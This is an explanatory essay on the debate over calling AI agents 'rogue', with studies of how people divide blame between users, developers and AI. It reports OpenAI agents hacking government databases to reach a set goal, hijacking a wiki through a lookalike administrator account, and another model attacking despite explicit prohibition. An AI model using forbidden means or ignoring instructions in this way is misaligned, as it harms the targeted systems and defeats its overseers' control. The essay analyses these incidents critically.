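After the Hugging Face attack, many headlines said the agents had gone "rogue", and critics objected that this excused the people responsible. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called talk of the models' autonomy or intent "a convenient framing" that lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while advertising its models as powerful. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in Fortune (2026), argued that describing AI in such human terms makes it harder to control. Anika Collier Navaroli's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) repeated the Associated Press's warning to journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand".

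The critics have good evidence about the company's role. Newport cites Financial Times reporting that OpenAI had adopted more aggressive training methods to compete with Anthropic and had been warned that this could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". Staff were reportedly "unsurprised" when one happened. Some headlines also leave people out entirely. For example, PBS News titled a 2026 article *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, although the article's own summary describes agents as handling tasks for humans.

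Others reply that harm nobody asked for still needs explaining. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that AI companies are responsible for their models but do not fully control them. Haggstrom accepts that OpenAI's agents were pursuing the goal they had been given, but this doesn't reassure him, because an AI can be dangerous without a goal of its own. He compares the agents to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that causes a catastrophe by pursuing a harmless goal, making paperclips, without limit.

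Part of the argument is about what "rogue" means. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said the system had "not gone rogue" because it did what it was asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluator Apollo Research, said it was rogue in the sense that OpenAI clearly hadn't intended the result. They could both accept the longer but more informative description "it used forbidden means to reach a goal that people had set".

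Higgins uses a stricter definition, under which a rogue agent independently does something prohibited. He argues that OpenAI had apparently never forbidden its agents from getting into Australian and US government databases, as later disclosures showed they had. But according to the New York Times reporting he quotes, the agents had been collecting fairly mundane data and resorted to hacking when they ran into difficulty. The lack of an explicit ban is a weak defence for that, as it would be for a research assistant who broke into an office to find a statistic.

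Higgins also thinks telling the agents not to hack would have been an easy solution. The reruns of UK AISI's incident suggest that this would help a lot but not completely, since Mythos 5 occasionally attacked even when explicitly told not to.

Readers can reject the word "rogue" and still take the incidents seriously. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Techdirt, 2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism, then describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board. The agents created an account whose name looked identical to an administrator's because a Cyrillic letter replaced one Latin "e". Calling the agents "rogue" adds nothing to that description, but saying they did what they were told doesn't explain why they took over the wiki or created the lookalike account.

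### How people divide cause and blame

The critics are in effect predicting that people will blame humans less if they believe an agent acted independently. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) came close to testing this with five experiments. British and American participants read a story in which a user and an AI both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. They then rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how much each had caused the losses and how much each was to blame.

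In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions. The table gives the average ratings.

| What the user and the AI did | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
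| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants rated the user much lower once the AI chose the means, but whether the AI also chose the goal made no significant difference. They therefore distinguished a direct command from goal framing, but treated goal framing much like an act nobody had asked for. People reading the news may do the same, taking "it was only told to pass a test" to mean "nobody told it anything".

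Participants also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party. When the user asked only for money, they rated the likelihood of losses without the user at 41 out of 100. A rerun test without the request would probably give a figure close to zero, because nothing else in the story set the AI to work. Some participants may have assumed that another user would have made a similar request.

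People see a human as more of a cause than an AI in the same role. In Carro and Lagnado's study, a user who told an AI to make money got a rating of 50.9 as a cause when the AI chose hacking. When the roles were reversed, the AI that gave the instruction got a rating only in the twenties.

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to the dispute over the word "rogue". It added a developer that had either ignored a warning from its own security tests or never run them. Participants rated the developer's causal role at about 78 in the first case and 82 in the second, even though in the second the AI itself had chosen to hack. Adding the developer lowered the ratings for the user but hardly changed those for the AI. People evidently still hold an AI's maker responsible when they believe the AI chose its own means, provided they know what the maker did wrong.

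That condition matters because a short news story may not mention the developer's decisions. The experiments also changed the facts of the story, not the words used to describe them, so they can't show what effect the word "rogue" has. Someone could test that by giving two groups the same facts and using the word with only one group.

An operator might also look less responsible simply because an incident report describes the software in more detail. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. In the version where the user asked only for money, the user's rating as a cause fell from 50.9 to 25.0, although the user had done nothing different.

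### Building the timer and still seeing a choice

Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, found that people who had built or modified their own AI companions still saw them as independent, even though they knew how the companions worked. The researchers inspected the code of twelve open-source projects and interviewed ten users, nine of whom described their companions as romantic partners.

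These companions work much like an OpenClaw agent. A timer wakes the model while the user is away, and the model may write a diary entry, revise its notes about the user, or send a message. The users in the study understood this, and some had set up the timers themselves. They still felt that the agent was independent because, in their view, it chose for itself what to do after waking up.

On the seven-point range, that reasonably describes open permission. The users knew who had switched on the timer, though they may have read more into the choice than was there. The study does not claim that the agents had feelings or preferences. It used social media to recruit people who had long relationships with their companions, so it can't show how common the experience is. It does show that explaining the mechanism to someone won't necessarily change their mind about whether the agent acted independently.

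The code also affected what users could control. In some of the projects, code enforced limits on when an agent could contact the user, while in others the limits were only instructions in the model's prompt. Users couldn't tell from the conversation which kind of limit applied.

### What surveys show about public belief

In September 2025, Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* asked 353 American adults about the AI assistant they used most. About 47% said it probably or definitely had no intentions, 37% said it did, and 16% were unsure. The margin of error was nearly seven points, so the survey shows little beyond a divided public. It also predates Moltbook and the incidents of 2026.

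Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* is based on a survey from July and August 2026, when the Hugging Face attack was in the news. But as its title suggests, it is about what people want AI to do. Someone can oppose putting AI in charge whether or not they believe it ever acts alone.

Neither survey can show whether the public is well calibrated. Testing that would require asking people for the probability that a particular agent acted without instruction, then finding out whether it did.

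### Questions to put to a claim

A reader can get a long way with a few questions before deciding whether to believe that an agent acted alone:

- Did the act happen at all? At least one widely shared Moltbook post never appeared on the site.
- What exactly did a person ask for? "Complete this security test" and "attack this company" can lead to the same headline.
- Did anyone forbid the act, or did the instructions just not mention it?
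- If the claim includes a percentage, what is it a percentage of?
- Would the evidence look any different if a person had secretly ordered the act? High speed and AI-sounding prose usually would not.
- Who holds the logs, and has anyone without a stake in the answer read them?
- Who gains if people believe the claim, and who gains if they don't? Nate's founder could raise money by denying that humans were involved, while MJ Rathbun's operator could avoid blame by denying an order.
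- When did this account appear, and what has changed since? The first reports on Hugging Face came more than a month before outsiders published what they had found in the agents' records.
- What probability would you give the claim now, and what discovery would change it? Someone who can't name any such discovery is probably arguing about what "autonomous" means.
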